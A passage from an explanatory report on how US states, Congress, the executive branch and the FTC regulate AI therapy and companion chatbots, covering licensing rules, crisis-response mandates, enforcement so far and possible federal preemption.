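Some licensing boards have acted without a new statute. From 1 January 2027, Arizona's behavioral health board will require professionals to obtain and document informed consent before providing services that involve AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The rule is broader than SB 903's consent rule, which applied only to recording and transcription. Texas now requires behavior analysts, who treat conditions such as autism, to check AI-assisted treatment materials personally and record in the client's file that they did. SB 903 would have required review but no record of it.

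None of the 2026 laws that Manatt describes copies Utah's offer of a legal defense in return for a safety policy. Most of the year's chatbot laws do, however, share Utah's basic disclosure rule, which requires operators to tell users that they are talking to AI. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* contrasts Utah's reliance on disclosure with other states' bans on therapeutic services.

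Far more legislative activity concerns companion chatbots. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states by late August. Ten of the 12 chatbot laws that Manatt counted for the year require systems to detect signs of self-harm or another mental health crisis and respond, for instance by referring the user to the 988 crisis line. New York went further in October and banned a dozen kinds of "unsafe" companion features for children (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). From 1 January 2027, the state's attorney general will be able to seek damages or the shutdown of a chatbot.

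For a suicidal person using a chatbot at home, these companion laws probably matter more than the therapy laws.

### Enforcement and effects

No fine or lawsuit under the Illinois, Nevada or Utah law appears to have become public by early December 2026, and there is no known court challenge to any of the three. Agencies may still have resolved complaints privately, and companies may have changed their products to avoid a case.

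At least one company, Slingshot AI, withdrew its therapy chatbot, Ash, from Illinois, the Associated Press reported in September 2025. People who downloaded it there saw a message urging them to email their legislators. Other companies were waiting for the law to become clearer before making changes.

The public cases against chatbot companies rely on older laws, such as the medical licensing law in Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI and the consumer protection laws in the eight states' suit against OpenAI. If Pennsylvania wins, other states may have less need for new therapy laws, but if it loses, legislators will have a stronger reason to pass laws that name AI companies directly, as Nevada did.

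There is also no known published study of how the three laws have affected patients. The main question is what users of withdrawn apps did next, which a count of those apps would not answer. Some may have found a therapist, while others may have gone without help or turned to ChatGPT, which would defeat much of the laws' purpose. Researchers could use surveys and records of crisis care to compare people in Illinois with people in neighboring states that allow the apps. Suicides in a single state are too rare to reveal a modest effect over one or two years.

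The lack of a research exemption makes evidence harder to collect in Illinois. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed a limited exemption for clinical research, on the grounds that the state could protect consumers and still lead in responsible health care innovation.

### Could the federal government override these laws?

President Donald Trump has pressed states to stop regulating AI, but an executive order cannot cancel a state statute. That normally takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

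President Trump's Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, directed the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome, and the Department of Commerce to publish an evaluation of such laws by 11 March 2026. According to Manatt, Commerce had not published it by the summer. The Justice Department had acted once, in support of xAI's suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because companies would have to consider traits such as race and sex when designing their systems. That argument would be of little use against a law on who may provide therapy.

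The order also directed officials to propose a national AI law that would not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety. That exception would cover California's SB 1119 and New York's new law, but the order has no similar exception for professional licensing. The child safety exception applies only to the proposed legislation, so it does not prevent the Justice Department from suing over a state's child safety law.

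Trump signed another AI order on 2 June 2026, but it mainly concerns cybersecurity and the most advanced AI models. Manatt expected it to have little effect on health care.

Congress could override state laws directly, but the most detailed proposal would probably leave the therapy laws in place. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. For three years, it would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would not block state laws on the use of AI or laws that apply to everyone.

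Illinois's ban on unlicensed therapy and its limits on therapists should both survive under that draft, because the ban regulates a service and the limits concern the use of AI. Utah's disclosure and privacy rules should survive too. Nevada's ban on AI "specifically programmed" to provide care is slightly more open to challenge, because a company could argue that it regulates how the company builds its model. The state would answer that the ban applies only when a company makes the system available to people in Nevada.

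Child safety laws could lead to more disputes. A rule that limits a child's time on a companion chatbot plainly concerns use. But a law that requires a company to prevent certain replies may force it to retrain its model, and the company could argue that the state is regulating development. The draft would need clear wording to settle this.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has released a separate draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, that would also override state AI laws. It would require AI developers to take reasonable care and let people sue them. That could help someone harmed by a therapy chatbot more than a licensing rule that only a state agency can enforce. But the act could threaten the Illinois approach if its final text overrode state laws broadly and made no exception for licensing.

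Neither draft had become law by late October, when Levy reported that Congress was doing little to regulate AI. Some narrower bills had advanced further. By late August, the House had passed the KIDS Act, and Senate committees had approved the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act, according to Gluck and Fryc. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

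### The Federal Trade Commission

Under existing law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, including in states that have not passed a law on AI therapy. For example, it could bring a case against a company that claimed without evidence that its chatbot cured depression.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has so far acted mainly by opening an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, focusing particularly on their effects on children and teenagers. It ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to provide information about their products. Such an inquiry can lead to a report or an enforcement case, but it is not an accusation that a company broke the law. In summer 2026, Manatt identified no new FTC activity on health AI since the first quarter.

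The inquiry focuses on companion chatbots and children, so it is less relevant to an adult who pays for an "AI therapist" app. The FTC does not appear to have brought a public case against a company for selling a chatbot as therapy, so for now it is mostly the states that decide what such a company may promise.
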